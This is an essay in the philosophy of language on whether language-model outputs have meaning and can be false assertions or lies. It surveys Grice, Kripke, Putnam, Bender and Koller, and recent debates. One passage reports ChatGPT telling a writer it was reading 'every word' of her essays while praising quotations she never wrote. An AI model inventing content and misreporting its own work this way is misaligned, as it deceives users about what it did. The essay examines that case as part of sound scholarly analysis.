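# Do Language Models' Outputs Express Propositions, and Can a Model Make a False Assertion?

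## What is being asked: sentences, propositions, intentionality and assertion

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of their output has the form of plain statements, and people call these statements right or wrong and complain when a chatbot invents a quotation. Philosophers of language disagree about whether these judgments are literally correct. An output can be wrong only if it says something about the world, and on some influential theories of meaning, a sentence does that only when a speaker with suitable intentions produces it. Even if an output says something about the world, whether the model or anyone else has claimed it is a separate question.

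The sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" is false. Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness in 1931. He showed, roughly, that if a consistent system of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms, there are arithmetical sentences it can neither prove nor disprove. The standard axioms for arithmetic are named after Giuseppe Peano, so the mistake is easy to make.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine three ways this sentence could appear, adapting a case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Ants at a picnic leave a pattern in the sand that looks just like it. Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends it as a text message. A language model outputs it in nearly the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, but the ants have said nothing, and a picnicker who reads the sand and objects that it was Gödel has supplied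 the meaning himself. Is the model's output more like the ants' pattern or Luke's message?

The ants and Luke make marks of the same shape, so shape alone can't settle the question. The comparison doesn't show what does, because Luke differs from the ants in many ways. He has beliefs, he wants to tell a friend something, and he picked up the name "Peano" from people who already used it. A model arguably shares some of these features and lacks others, so much of the dispute is about which ones matter.

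### Strings, sentences and propositions

A string is a sequence of characters, considered apart from any meaning. The ants and Luke produced the same string. A sentence is a string that belongs to a language and has the grammar and meaning that language gives it. Whether the ants made an English sentence or only a string that looks like one is already a philosophical question.

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses on a particular occasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Propositions* defines propositions as the primary bearers of truth and falsity and as things that different people can believe in common. A French translation of Luke's message would be a different sentence that expresses the same proposition. One sentence can also express different propositions on different occasions. Smith looks out of a window in London and thinks "it is raining". Ramirez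 wakes under a clear sky in Madrid, trusts yesterday's forecast and thinks the same words. Smith is right and Ramirez is wrong, so they can't have believed the same thing.

A sentence's truth conditions are how the world must be for the sentence, as someone uses it, to be true. Luke's message is true if Peano, the man, proved that arithmetic is incomplete. He didn't, so the message has the truth value false rather than true.

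Some philosophers doubt that propositions exist. Two synonymous sentences have something in common, as two red things do, but it doesn't follow in either case that both are related to some third object. G. E. Moore believed in propositions before Christmas 1910 and had turned sceptical by the new year, partly because a false belief seemed to him to have nothing real as its object. The dispute about language models depends little on whether propositions exist. Anyone who dislikes propositions can ask instead whether the output has truth conditions, and the answer will still be different for the ants and for Luke.

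Gottlob Frege, the founder of modern logic, held that "Kepler died in misery" and its denial both presuppose that "Kepler" names someone, so if it names nobody, the sentence is neither true nor false. J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, counted an assertion whose presupposed reference fails as void, like a legal procedure carried out with the wrong formula. If "Peano" in a model's output refers to nobody, the output isn't about Peano, so it can't be a false claim about him. This is why Mandelkern and Linzen concentrate on reference, which they think the history of the name may be enough to secure.

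So there are three questions here, and people who wonder whether a chatbot "really says" anything tend to ask them all at once:

- Does the output express a proposition?
- Does the model have internal states with propositional content, such as a belief that Peano proved incompleteness?
- Does the model assert anything, that is, put a proposition forward as true?

The answers can differ. A recorded station announcement expresses a proposition although the loudspeaker believes nothing. A chess program may represent the board position internally but output only moves. A model might produce the string with Peano's name in it even though it represents internally that Gödel proved incompleteness, and no one could tell from the output alone. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that the output expresses a proposition and explicitly set aside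 whether Claude itself means anything by it.

### Being about something

Luke's message is about Peano, and philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) note in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word comes from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming and is only loosely connected with doing things intentionally, which confuses almost everyone at first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Intentionality* warns against this confusion, since intentions are just one kind of mental state that has intentionality, along with beliefs, hopes and hatreds.

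Aboutness is an odd relation because a belief can be about something that doesn't exist. Nobody can sit on a nonexistent chair, but people have held beliefs about phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists invoked to explain burning and that turned out not to exist. Error depends on the same feature, since to be mistaken, something has to represent the world as different from how it is.

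A map of Paris is about Paris because people drew it to show the city and use it to find their way around. Its intentionality is derived, meaning that it depends on someone else's interpretation or purposes. A person's belief that the Louvre is north of the river doesn't seem to need anyone to interpret it, and philosophers who accept this say that beliefs have original intentionality. John Searle built much of his philosophy on this contrast. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as holding that the meaning of words is derived and rests on the mind's intrinsic intentionality.

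Text that no person wrote can also have derived intentionality. At many railway stations, a program turns operating data into messages on electronic signs, such as "The 9.15 is running ten minutes late." Engineers built the program so that its words would match its data, which explains how a message can be wrong. On John Haugeland's account of such systems, as Stone and Stojnić report it, people interpret the outputs so that they consistently make sense in light of the inputs.

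Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots differ from station signs. A chatbot generally has no stock of data that it must put into words, and no engineer decided in advance which words should convey what. When ChatGPT produced the phrase "those pieces", apparently for a user's essays, no designer had decided that it would need to refer to them or which words it should use. The argument is good, but it rules out only one source of derived content, the designers' plans for particular outputs. The people who wrote the training text and the people who read the output remain possible sources.

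Derived intentionality also makes a machine's errors depend on what people want it to do, as Dennett and Haugeland illustrate with a vending machine that accepts American quarters. When a worthless slug sets it off, it has made a "mistake", but only because its owners wanted it to detect quarters. If they ship it to Panama to detect quarter-balboas, which have the same weight and size, the same physical response to an American quarter now counts as the mistake, though nothing inside the machine has changed. By the same reasoning, a model that outputs the Peano sentence has malfunctioned if it is there to help with homework, but has done its job if a teacher wanted wrong options for a multiple-choice test. The sentence, if it is a sentence, is false in both cases, so whether a machine has malfunctioned is a separate question from whether its words are false.

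Daniel Dennett came to argue that nothing, including people, has original intentionality. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his case fails for the contents of thoughts. If Dennett is right, the objection that a language model's meaning is merely derived doesn't single out models, because it would apply to Luke too.

### What the words mean and what the speaker means

Sentence meaning is what the words themselves mean, while speaker meaning is what the person using them meant to convey. If someone asks where John is spending the summer and is told "Somewhere in Canada", they will gather that the speaker doesn't know exactly where, although that isn't part of what the words mean.

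Paul Grice gave the standard analysis of speaker meaning in 1957, basing it on communicative intentions. A speaker with such an intention intends to get something across to an audience, partly through their recognising that very intention. When Luke sends his message, he wants his friend to believe something about Peano, and he expects this to work partly because the friend can see that he is trying to tell him. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) describes this kind of intention in an everyday exchange. Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. Bob knows that a person is asking, has some idea of what she wants to know, and answers "Burundi" to inform her.

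The two kinds of meaning usually coincide, but they can differ by accident. Stone and Stojnić describe a Dr X who wants a patient called Mary to have her medication at six. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells the nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, at four, so the nurse gives the drug to Jane at seven. Dr X meant neither Jane nor seven o'clock, yet the nurse can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. In a second version, Dr X accidentally sends the nurse a text meant for his child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm".

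These cases make it hard to hold that words mean only what their user had in mind. It is less clear that they support the claim that a chatbot's words have meaning. Dr X did intend to speak English, to pick out someone by pointing, and to give an instruction, though his plan went wrong in the details. His case shows that what words mean can differ from what the speaker intended, but not that words could have meaning without any such intentions in the background.

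### False sentences, false assertions, mistakes and lies

Frege separated the content of an utterance from its force, which is what the speaker does with the content. The American logician C. S. Peirce similarly held that the same proposition can be affirmed, doubted, wished or put as a question. The clearest evidence comes from conditionals. Suppose the logic teacher says, "If Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, then the textbook is wrong." The Peano sentence has its ordinary meaning here and is false, but the teacher hasn't asserted it.

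A false sentence only has to express a proposition that isn't true. A false assertion also requires someone to put the proposition forward as true. Philosophers have long disagreed about what this involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Assertion* sorts the theories by whether they appeal to norms and by whether they focus on the content or the hearer.

An honest mistake also requires a belief. In Mandelkern and Linzen's fuller version of the story, Luke has read one article about Peano, which consists of the single sentence "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He believes it and passes it on, so he sincerely asserts something false.

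If Luke had known the message was false and had sent it to make a classmate fail the exam, it would have been a lie. Austin treated lying as an abuse of assertion, like making a promise without meaning to keep it. The mismatch between what a speaker asserts and what he believes makes the assertion a lie, and many philosophers conclude that a lie needn't be false. If Luke believes that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete but texts "Gödel proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in order to deceive, he accidentally tells the truth, but on their view he has still lied.

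Complaints about chatbots differ in how much they presuppose. "That answer is false" presupposes only that the output expresses a proposition. "It lied to me" also presupposes that the model made an assertion and has a belief that conflicts with it. Someone who thinks that models have no beliefs can still call the answer false, but can't call it a lie or excuse it as an honest mistake.

### How a model produces text

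The software first splits the text so far into tokens, each a whole word or part of one, and replaces each token with a numerical ID. It then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each ID. Many layers of arithmetic adjust every vector using the others, largely through an operation called attention, so that the vector for "racket" near "tennis" differs from the vector for "racket" near "noise". The model uses the result to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into a probability distribution, in which a token with score *z* has probability *e*<sup>*z*</sup> divided by the sum of that same quantity over all tokens. The software draws a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The numbers that govern the arithmetic come from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts them to raise the probability of the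 token that actually came next in a vast body of human text. Developers usually train the model further on ratings. People judge sample answers, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict their judgments, and further optimisation makes answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

That description mentions neither Peano nor truth. Shanahan makes this point with two prompts. A model will probably continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". The first continuation is correct because of a historical fact and the second because of what happens in a novel, but the model produces both by the same procedure. Shanahan concludes that the bare model, the trained network by itself, has no notion of truth or falsehood. This conclusion is too hasty, because a description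 of Luke's brain as cells exchanging chemicals wouldn't mention Peano either, and nobody takes that to show that Luke has no beliefs about Peano. What the model's arithmetic represents is partly an empirical question, which an outline of the procedure doesn't settle.

Shanahan's other distinction, between a bare model and a chatbot, is harder to reject. A bare model only continues text, while a chatbot is a larger system that puts the user's question into a script. In his simple example, the script is a hidden preface introducing a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI agent. Current systems also add retrieved documents and intermediate reasoning. Anyone who says that "the model" asserts or believes something should say whether they mean the network or the whole system.

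### Three claims that cannot all be true

Stone and Stojnić boil the dispute about meaning down to three claims. Each has real support, and they are jointly inconsistent:

- Chatbot talk is meaningful.
- Chatbots must have communicative intentions for their talk to be meaningful.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Support for the view that chatbot output is meaningful comes largely from how people criticise it. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It replied that it was reading "every word" and praised lines she had never written. Anyone who calls those quotations fabricated is treating the output as being about her essays, and as false. A sceptic can say instead that the system produced strings that readers are prone to take as claims about her essays. Stone and Stojnić rightly find such paraphrases cumbersome,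 but a cumbersome description can still be correct.

Philosophers of language widely accept that meaning requires communicative intentions. In the sentence "He noticed a weird racket in the closet", "racket" could be either of two English words with the same spelling, one for a noise and one for a piece of sports equipment. David Kaplan held that the speaker's intention determines which word the speaker has used. He said something similar about "that" and "there", whose reference shifts from one use to the next. If he is right, there may be no fact about which words a string contains, let alone what they mean, without an intention behind it.

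The case that chatbots have no such intentions rests on how they work. A reward model scores texts, and nothing guarantees that texts conveying one particular proposition will score higher than texts conveying another. The reward model is based on ratings from paid workers, not from the person reading the answer. Intending to do something also involves a commitment that limits later deliberation, and it isn't obvious that choosing high-scoring text involves any such commitment. These are reasons for doubt rather than a proof, and Stone and Stojnić themselves write that chatbots "may well lack" the relevant intentions. The weak point is the inference from what training rewards to what the trained system has. Evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, not for conveying propositions, yet people have communicative intentions.

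Every position has to reject some plausible claim about meaning or intentions. Emily Bender and colleagues, whose 2021 paper introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots", deny that chatbot talk is meaningful, as do the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever accept that it is meaningful and hold that chatbots have intentions. On their "Whole Hog Thesis", ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent that has beliefs and desires and makes assertions. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaningful talk requires communicative intentions, whether from chatbots or from people, so they can call the Peano output false without attributing a mind to the machine.

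Mandelkern and Linzen don't fit neatly into this scheme. They deny that a speaker needs substantive knowledge of what a word refers to, but they allow that reference might require a minimal intention, the kind a small child has, to use words as the surrounding community does. They leave open whether a language model could have even that intention.

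## The case that model outputs express no propositions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue from two premises that a language model's outputs have no literal meaning. The first is that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions. The second is that language models can't have suitable intentions, not even the intention to use words as other people do, which a small child can have. If they are right, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" isn't false when a model outputs it, and it wouldn't be true with Gödel's name in place of Peano's.

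### What Sita says about the bat

Much of the case for intentions rests on ambiguous sentences. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." "Bat" is two English words with one spelling, one for a flying mammal and the other for a piece of sports equipment. Both are count nouns, so the grammar is the same either way. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, what Sita has said depends on which word she means.

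Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in the window, mistakes it for the animal, and says that it is a bat. Everyone else can see what it is, and they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. On their interpretation she is right, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false. If it is false, then her intention, rather than the situation or her audience, determined what she said, even though her hearers had no reason to interpret her that way.

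They don't report a survey, and the judgment may be less clear than they suppose. Sita plainly has a false belief about the window, and that can easily influence how we judge her words. The case of the doctor who pointed at Room 9 also counts against the judgment, since what he said seems to depend on where he pointed and not on the patient he had in mind. Still, it is hard to hear Sita's "bat" as the word for sports equipment. Something about Sita seems to determine which word she used, though it may not be an intention, because people who make slips of the tongue say words they never intended.

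Sita can also use the word without knowing which meaning it has. If she overhears the sentence and can't tell which kind of bat the speaker means, she can still report, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Her word then means whatever the speaker's did. But if she is looking at the window herself and can't tell whether the thing is an animal or a piece of equipment, it would be very odd for her to assert that a bat is stuck there. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that unless she is deferring to someone else, she must have one meaning or the other in mind. They think such deference is rare with ambiguous words. But a language model looks more like Sita when she is reporting what she heard than when she is looking at the window, so it matters a great deal whether a model can defer.

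Pronouns raise the same problem, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Most readers will picture Maya in her own glasses. Readers who know that Sita can only see distant things with her red glasses on will picture Sita in hers. Given other background information, they could take Maya to be wearing Sita's. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that only the speaker's intention can settle who is wearing whose glasses, so nothing settles it if a model outputs the sentences. Stone and Stojnić think instead that rules of the language determine what pronouns refer to.

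Whether "Malik is quite tall" is true depends on whom he is being compared with. Malik is five and 130 cm tall, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye put the average for boys his age at 102 to 109 cm. The sentence is true if Sita uses it to compare him with other five-year-old boys and false if she uses it to compare him with people in general. They say that if a model outputs the sentence, the comparison remains indeterminate unless the output relies on the user's prompt. This exception deserves more attention than they give it, because a chatbot's output nearly always follows a prompt. If a parent asks whether Malik is tall for his age and the chatbot outputs "Malik is quite tall", the parent has supplied the comparison. So someone other than the producer can apparently determine part of what a sentence expresses.

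The meaning of "There is something in the boot" depends on which variety of English the speaker is using. A boot is footwear in Canada, but in Britain it can also be the storage space at the back of a car. Which variety Sita is using depends partly on her intention. If she is speaking to Canadians in Toronto, she can't mean the back of a car, because she has no reason to think they would understand her. On this view, intentions are therefore necessary but not sufficient.

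### From ambiguous words to every word

No word in the Peano sentence is ambiguous in the way "bat" is. The closest is "incomplete", which usually means "unfinished" outside logic. If a speaker's intentions only determined which of a word's existing English meanings applied, a model's output could still express a definite proposition by using only words with one meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore need a more general argument.

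Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the point that marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves. The philosopher David Lewis noted that there are infinitely many possible languages, and so infinitely many ways to interpret any set of marks. In one of those languages "Peano" names Gödel, and the Peano sentence is true. English speakers don't use the name that way because they have a different convention, and conventions are arbitrary. "Awful" and "bully" have changed their meanings, and English might never have existed if the Angles and Saxons had died out before they reached Britain. But people can only communicate if they converge on an interpretation, so something has to determine which conventions govern each use of a word. In the boot case it is the speaker's intention, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this holds for every word.

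On this view, to say something in a language, a speaker needs some beliefs about what her words mean in that language, an intention to say that thing, and some beliefs about how other people, or her future self, will interpret the words.

Most of these steps are hard to dispute, but the last one is weak. Because conventions are arbitrary, something has to connect a string to English rather than to one of the endless alternatives. A speaker's intentions can do that, but it doesn't follow that nothing else can. A model's string comes from a system that learned from English text, and it usually follows a question in English. The ants' pattern in the sand has neither connection. Hattiangadi and Schoubye need a reason beyond arbitrariness why such connections aren't enough.

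### Intentions that nobody has to think about

Ordinary speakers don't seem to do anything so elaborate. A child can use many words competently before she has any concept of a convention or of meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the attitudes they require can be implicit. An explicit belief consists of concepts and has a proposition as its content, and the believer can put it into words. An implicit attitude stores information in some other form, and it shows in what a person does even if she can't put it into words. People with amnesia keep many abilities that rely on such information even though their explicit memory is damaged.

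On this account, someone has implicit beliefs about a system if she has internal units that correspond to its parts, and the properties of these units vary systematically with the properties of the parts, roughly as marks on a map correspond to places. A speaker's implicit beliefs about meaning consist in having concepts that correspond to the words she understands. Sita, for example, has two concepts for "bat", one for each meaning. An implicit intention is a connection between an internal state and behaviour. If a thought containing her animal concept causes Sita to say that a bat is stuck in the window, she intends to talk about the animal.

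The same account covers Luke, whom Hattiangadi and Schoubye replace with Lucy, a student who gets the mistake from a webpage. Lucy acquires a concept by reading the page, and this concept explains her later uses of "Peano", even though she never resolves to use the name as the webpage does. If she then called her pet aardvark Peano, she would need a second concept for the aardvark. So people can easily have the minimal intention that Mandelkern and Linzen had in mind, because it only requires an internal state with the right history that leads them to produce the word.

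This makes the premise about models easier to test. We only need to ask whether a model has internal states that correspond to what words mean and explain which words it produces, without finding a moment when it decides to speak English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models have no such states, citing tokenisation, training, processing and randomness.

### Tokens and the two kinds of bat

Byte pair encoding, a common way to build a model's set of tokens, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the sequences that occur most often. English text will probably yield tokens for "ee" and "ea" but not for "aa". The method ignores meaning, so the tokens needn't match words or their meaningful parts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model loses even the information about which units are meaningful.

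This is a loss at the input, but a system can make up for it later, as people have to do with speech. Stone and Stojnić point out that "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can sound identical in casual speech, so hearers have to work out where each word begins and ends.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model can't keep the two kinds of bat apart, because the characters b, a and t get the same vector whether the text is about mammals or sport. That is true only of the vector that the model first looks up, before later layers adjust it to the surrounding text. Older systems such as word2vec stopped at the look-up vector. On one mathematical model of those systems, which *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes, the vector for an ambiguous word is roughly an average of the vectors its separate senses would have had:

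*v*<sub>bat</sub> ≈ *p*<sub>animal</sub> *v*<sub>animal</sub> + *p*<sub>sport</sub> *v*<sub>sport</sub>

Here each *p* is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. Nobody could tell from such an average which kind of bat is in the window, so the objection works well against word2vec. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, training separates the vectors for different senses. Stone and Stojnić give the example of "racket". Words like "serve" and "fault" appear near one sense and words like "din" and "banging" near the other, so a model predicts the text better if it gives the two senses different vectors.

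Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured the separation in three models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. For each model they used 240 to 260 pairs of sentences that use the same word with different meanings, such as "The cat chased the mouse across the kitchen floor" and "I need to replace the batteries in my wireless mouse." At every layer they compared the word's two vectors by cosine distance, which is 0 when the vectors point the same way. In all three models the vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and partly came back together in the late ones, but the models' next-token predictions kept diverging and differed most at the end. The researchers also copied a word's vector from one sentence into the other and let the model continue. They report that even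 the late vectors determined the output, although they were close together.

One of the examples Scott and colleagues give of the copying experiment can't support this last result. It pairs "I went to the bank for money" with "I went to the bank for fishing." These models process text from left to right, so the vector at a word reflects only that word and the text before it. The two sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so the vector there is the same in both, and copying it across changes nothing. The mouse sentences don't have this problem, because "cat" and "wireless" come before "mouse".

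The claim that "bat" has a single encoding is therefore wrong about the states that produce a model's output. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same mistake about names. They say a model has just one vector for "Muhammad", so when it tells a customer with that name his credit score, it might be referring to a famous boxer. The look-up vector is the same in both cases, but the vectors in later layers will reflect whether the surrounding text is about credit or boxing.

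But the vectors can separate the senses only as far as the text does. Suppose a model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" and the earlier text doesn't suggest wildlife or sport. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes a similar case in which an image generator received only the words "a bat". Its activity included patterns associated with animals and others associated with baseball, although it drew a flying bat in all five runs. Amplifying five of the baseball patterns made a baseball bat appear beside the animal, and amplifying them further replaced the animal with a baseball player in most runs. An image generator isn't a language model, but the experiment shows how a word's meaning can remain unsettled inside a system whose output looks definite. Sita has just looked at the window, and her thought isn't unsettled in this way. So the bat example still counts against a model when there is no context,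 which is rare in conversations with chatbots.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's broader worry is that a transformer can't know whether its vectors encode language or "the brain activity of a fish", because engineers also train transformers on images, proteins and brain scans. This is a fair description of the architecture before training, but after training, a network that learned from English has very different weights from one that learned from proteins. People can also tell seeing from hearing even though their nerve cells don't carry labels either.

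### Prediction, subway directions and dice

The argument from training is that models learn only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they have are about which tokens go together, and any implicit intention is to get the next token right. But what a process selects for doesn't settle what its products contain, as the comparison with evolution showed. The argument also fits badly with Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit belief, which depends on what a system's internal units correspond to, and finding that out requires examining the units.

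They compare how a speaker and a model would process a request for directions from Jackson Heights, in Queens, to New York University. The speaker, Sita, understands the names, remembers that the F train runs from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street, near the university, wants to answer honestly, and does. A model, in their description, only works out how strongly the question's tokens are related to those in its vocabulary. They say it has no memories of Jackson Heights to consult. This may be true, but their description skips the layers between input and output, where any such memories would be.

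Their better argument is based on randomness. The software that draws each token usually has a setting called temperature, *T*. It divides every score by *T* before turning the scores into probabilities, so a token with score *z* has a probability proportional to *e*<sup>*z*/*T*</sup>. A low temperature makes the top token almost certain, while a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite 0.7 or 0.8 as the best setting. Sita can also choose among different wordings, but hers all say the same thing, while a model's options can contradict each other.

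Suppose that after "The logician who proved incompleteness was", a model gives "Gödel" a probability of 97 per cent and "Peano" 3 per cent. About one run in thirty will produce the false sentence, and later tokens will fit it, because each draw depends on the earlier ones. It is hard to think of a belief or intention that would explain why "Peano" came out. But this argument applies only to improbable outputs. When the model produces "Gödel", whatever state made that name so probable does explain why it came out. Developers can also remove the randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. Nobody thinks this gives a model intentions, so randomness can't be why it lacks them.

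### The earlier argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020) made an earlier argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They argued that a system can't learn meaning if it learns only from form. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intention that people can use *e* to evoke. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*. They also assumed that a language pairs each expression with a conventional meaning, which stays constant across uses. Both kinds of pairing connect words to something outside language. Text contains only the words, so they concluded that a system can't learn the connection from text.

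Bender and Koller's thought experiment concerns two English speakers, A and B, alone on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't follow them because it doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it replies "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for advice, and the octopus can't help. GPT-2, a 2019 language model, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear problem.

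This argument's prediction about behaviour hasn't held up. The first version of ChatGPT, in 2022, handled only text and could already give sensible advice about bears. The conceptual argument depends on what meaning is. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof convincing on some mainstream definitions of "meaning" but not all. If meaning is a relation to a reality outside language, a system that meets the world only through language has no access to it. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) disputes even that, on the grounds that systems which learn separately from text and from images develop similar internal structures. This suggests that the statistics of text carry some information about the things people write about, though it may still leave open what those structures represent.

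Hattiangadi and Schoubye distinguish their argument from Bender and Koller's. On their reading, Bender and Koller hold that a model can't intend to refer to bats because it has had no contact with any. They object that lack of contact can't be decisive, since plenty of people refer to Aristotle without having had any contact with him. They think the problem is that nothing in the model selects one meaning of "bat" over the other, which would be a problem even if the model were just deferring to other speakers. Bender and Koller also argue that the octopus doesn't understand its messages, but they let A use the messages' conventional English meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a string has conventional meaning on a given occasion only if whoever or whatever produces it has latched on to the convention.

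### After the corrections

In practice the two arguments are harder to keep apart. Hattiangadi and Schoubye support their premise about models partly by saying that models train only on text and so have no information about what words refer to. They name ChatGPT and Gemini as examples, but Google announced Gemini in 2023 as a model that had learned from images, audio and video as well as text. Bender and Koller had already set aside systems that learn from text together with photographs, and accepted that such systems might learn some meaning. They made a similar concession about program code that includes tests, because the tests show what a program should output for a given input. Developers now routinely train models on whether the programs the models write pass such tests.

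Pictures help more with "bat" than with "Peano", because a photograph can show what a bat looks like but not who proved a theorem. Luke also knows Peano only from something he read, so if learning a name from text alone stopped it from referring, his message wouldn't be about Peano either.

Letting a chatbot search the web, run programs or produce pages of reasoning before it answers makes less difference. Stone and Stojnić argue that these additions, if anything, make it harder to attribute communicative intentions to the system, because the same reward model still guides the choice of output and the basis for that choice becomes less transparent. Stone and Stojnić reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's conclusion, but this argument gives it some support. The support is limited because Stone and Stojnić are discussing Grice's kind of intention, and a system could lack that kind while still having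 the much less demanding implicit intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best remaining point is that even if a model's tokens matched the words of English exactly, there would still be infinitely many ways to interpret its vectors. A model might distinguish the two kinds of bat without anything making one of its vectors stand for mammals. Context-dependent vectors don't remove this difficulty. But the same difficulty arises for Sita, whose animal concept is presumably a pattern in her brain that one could also interpret in endless ways. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take it for granted that her concept means the animal. If it does because she has seen bats, or learned the word from people who had, then the question is whether a model's connection to bats is good enough for one of its vectors to mean the animal too. This is close to the question Bender and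 Koller raised.

The case for models has another gap, because separate vectors for a word's separate senses aren't yet thoughts. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account, Sita intends to say that a bat is stuck in the window because a thought with that content leads her to say it. To intend to say that Peano proved incompleteness, a model would need an internal state with that whole content, and the state would have to explain the output. The experiments on ambiguous words don't show that models have such states. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye aren't entitled to say that models *cannot* have the attitudes that meaning requires, because the facts about tokens, prediction and temperature don't show that models lack these states.

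### Ersatz meaning

If model outputs are meaningless, it is puzzling that people learn things from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain this with a version of the ant story. Sita finds a trail in the sand that looks like "A bat is stuck in the window." She knows that an ant made it by accident, but she can't help reading it. She will take it to be about an animal or about sports equipment, depending on which concept comes to mind. In effect, she pretends that a competent English speaker wrote it, though if pressed she will agree that the trail itself means nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the meaning she attributes to the trail ersatz meaning, and they think that readers attribute the same kind of meaning to chatbot outputs.

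Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that there is no fact about what "bat" means here. The user takes it to mean the animal because the output would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. On their view, a user who took it to mean sports equipment would have made a poor choice, but she wouldn't have misunderstood, because there was nothing to understand. They advise choosing, other things being equal, the interpretation from which one can expect to learn the most. They seem to follow this advice themselves when they cite ChatGPT for the average height of a five-year-old boy.

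The Peano sentence is a problem for this advice. Readers take it to be about Peano, because that is how a competent English speaker would use the name. If they took "Peano" to stand for Gödel, the sentence would be true, and a reader who didn't know who had proved incompleteness could learn something from it. So the pretence must determine the interpretation before the question of benefit arises. When a reader calls the sentence false, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can say that it is false within the pretence.

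It is less clear how a reader can gain knowledge this way. When Sita tells someone the way to the university, that person can rely on her word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a model's output isn't testimony if it asserts nothing, and they leave open how people learn from it. One possible model is a thermometer. Its readings aren't testimony, but anyone who can read them can learn the temperature because they reliably match it. Chatbot outputs would similarly have to match the facts when people read them as English. If they often do, readers' interpretation doesn't explain why, even if it gives the outputs their meaning. The obvious explanation is that the people who wrote the training text were using the same words to say true things.

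## The case that words keep their meaning whatever produces them

Mathematicians used the name "Peano" for Giuseppe Peano long before language models existed, and models learned the name from what people wrote about him. Semantic externalists think that such facts, which lie outside a speaker's mind, help determine what the speaker's words refer to. If the same holds for models, a model's "Peano" refers to Peano, and the sentence about incompleteness is false when a model outputs it, just as when Luke sends it to a friend.

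### Names, water and elms

Externalists reject an older theory on which a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs. Saul Kripke attacked that theory in *Naming and Necessity*, using Peano as one of his examples. All that many people believe about Peano is that he discovered the standard axioms for arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind discovered them first. The older theory implies that when these people say Peano discovered the axioms, they are talking about Dedekind and are right. Kripke thought they were clearly talking about Peano, which makes their claim false.

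In Kripke's picture, someone gives a person or thing a name, and other people then pick the name up from one another. A speaker later in this chain refers to whatever originally received the name, even if she knows nothing else about it. The picture is idealised, because many words have no single moment of origin.

Hilary Putnam made a similar point about words for substances. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks the same as water, is a different chemical, XYZ. Before modern chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But people on Earth can truly say that Twin Earth has no water. Their word refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and the Twin Earth word refers to XYZ, because those are the liquids each population used its word for.

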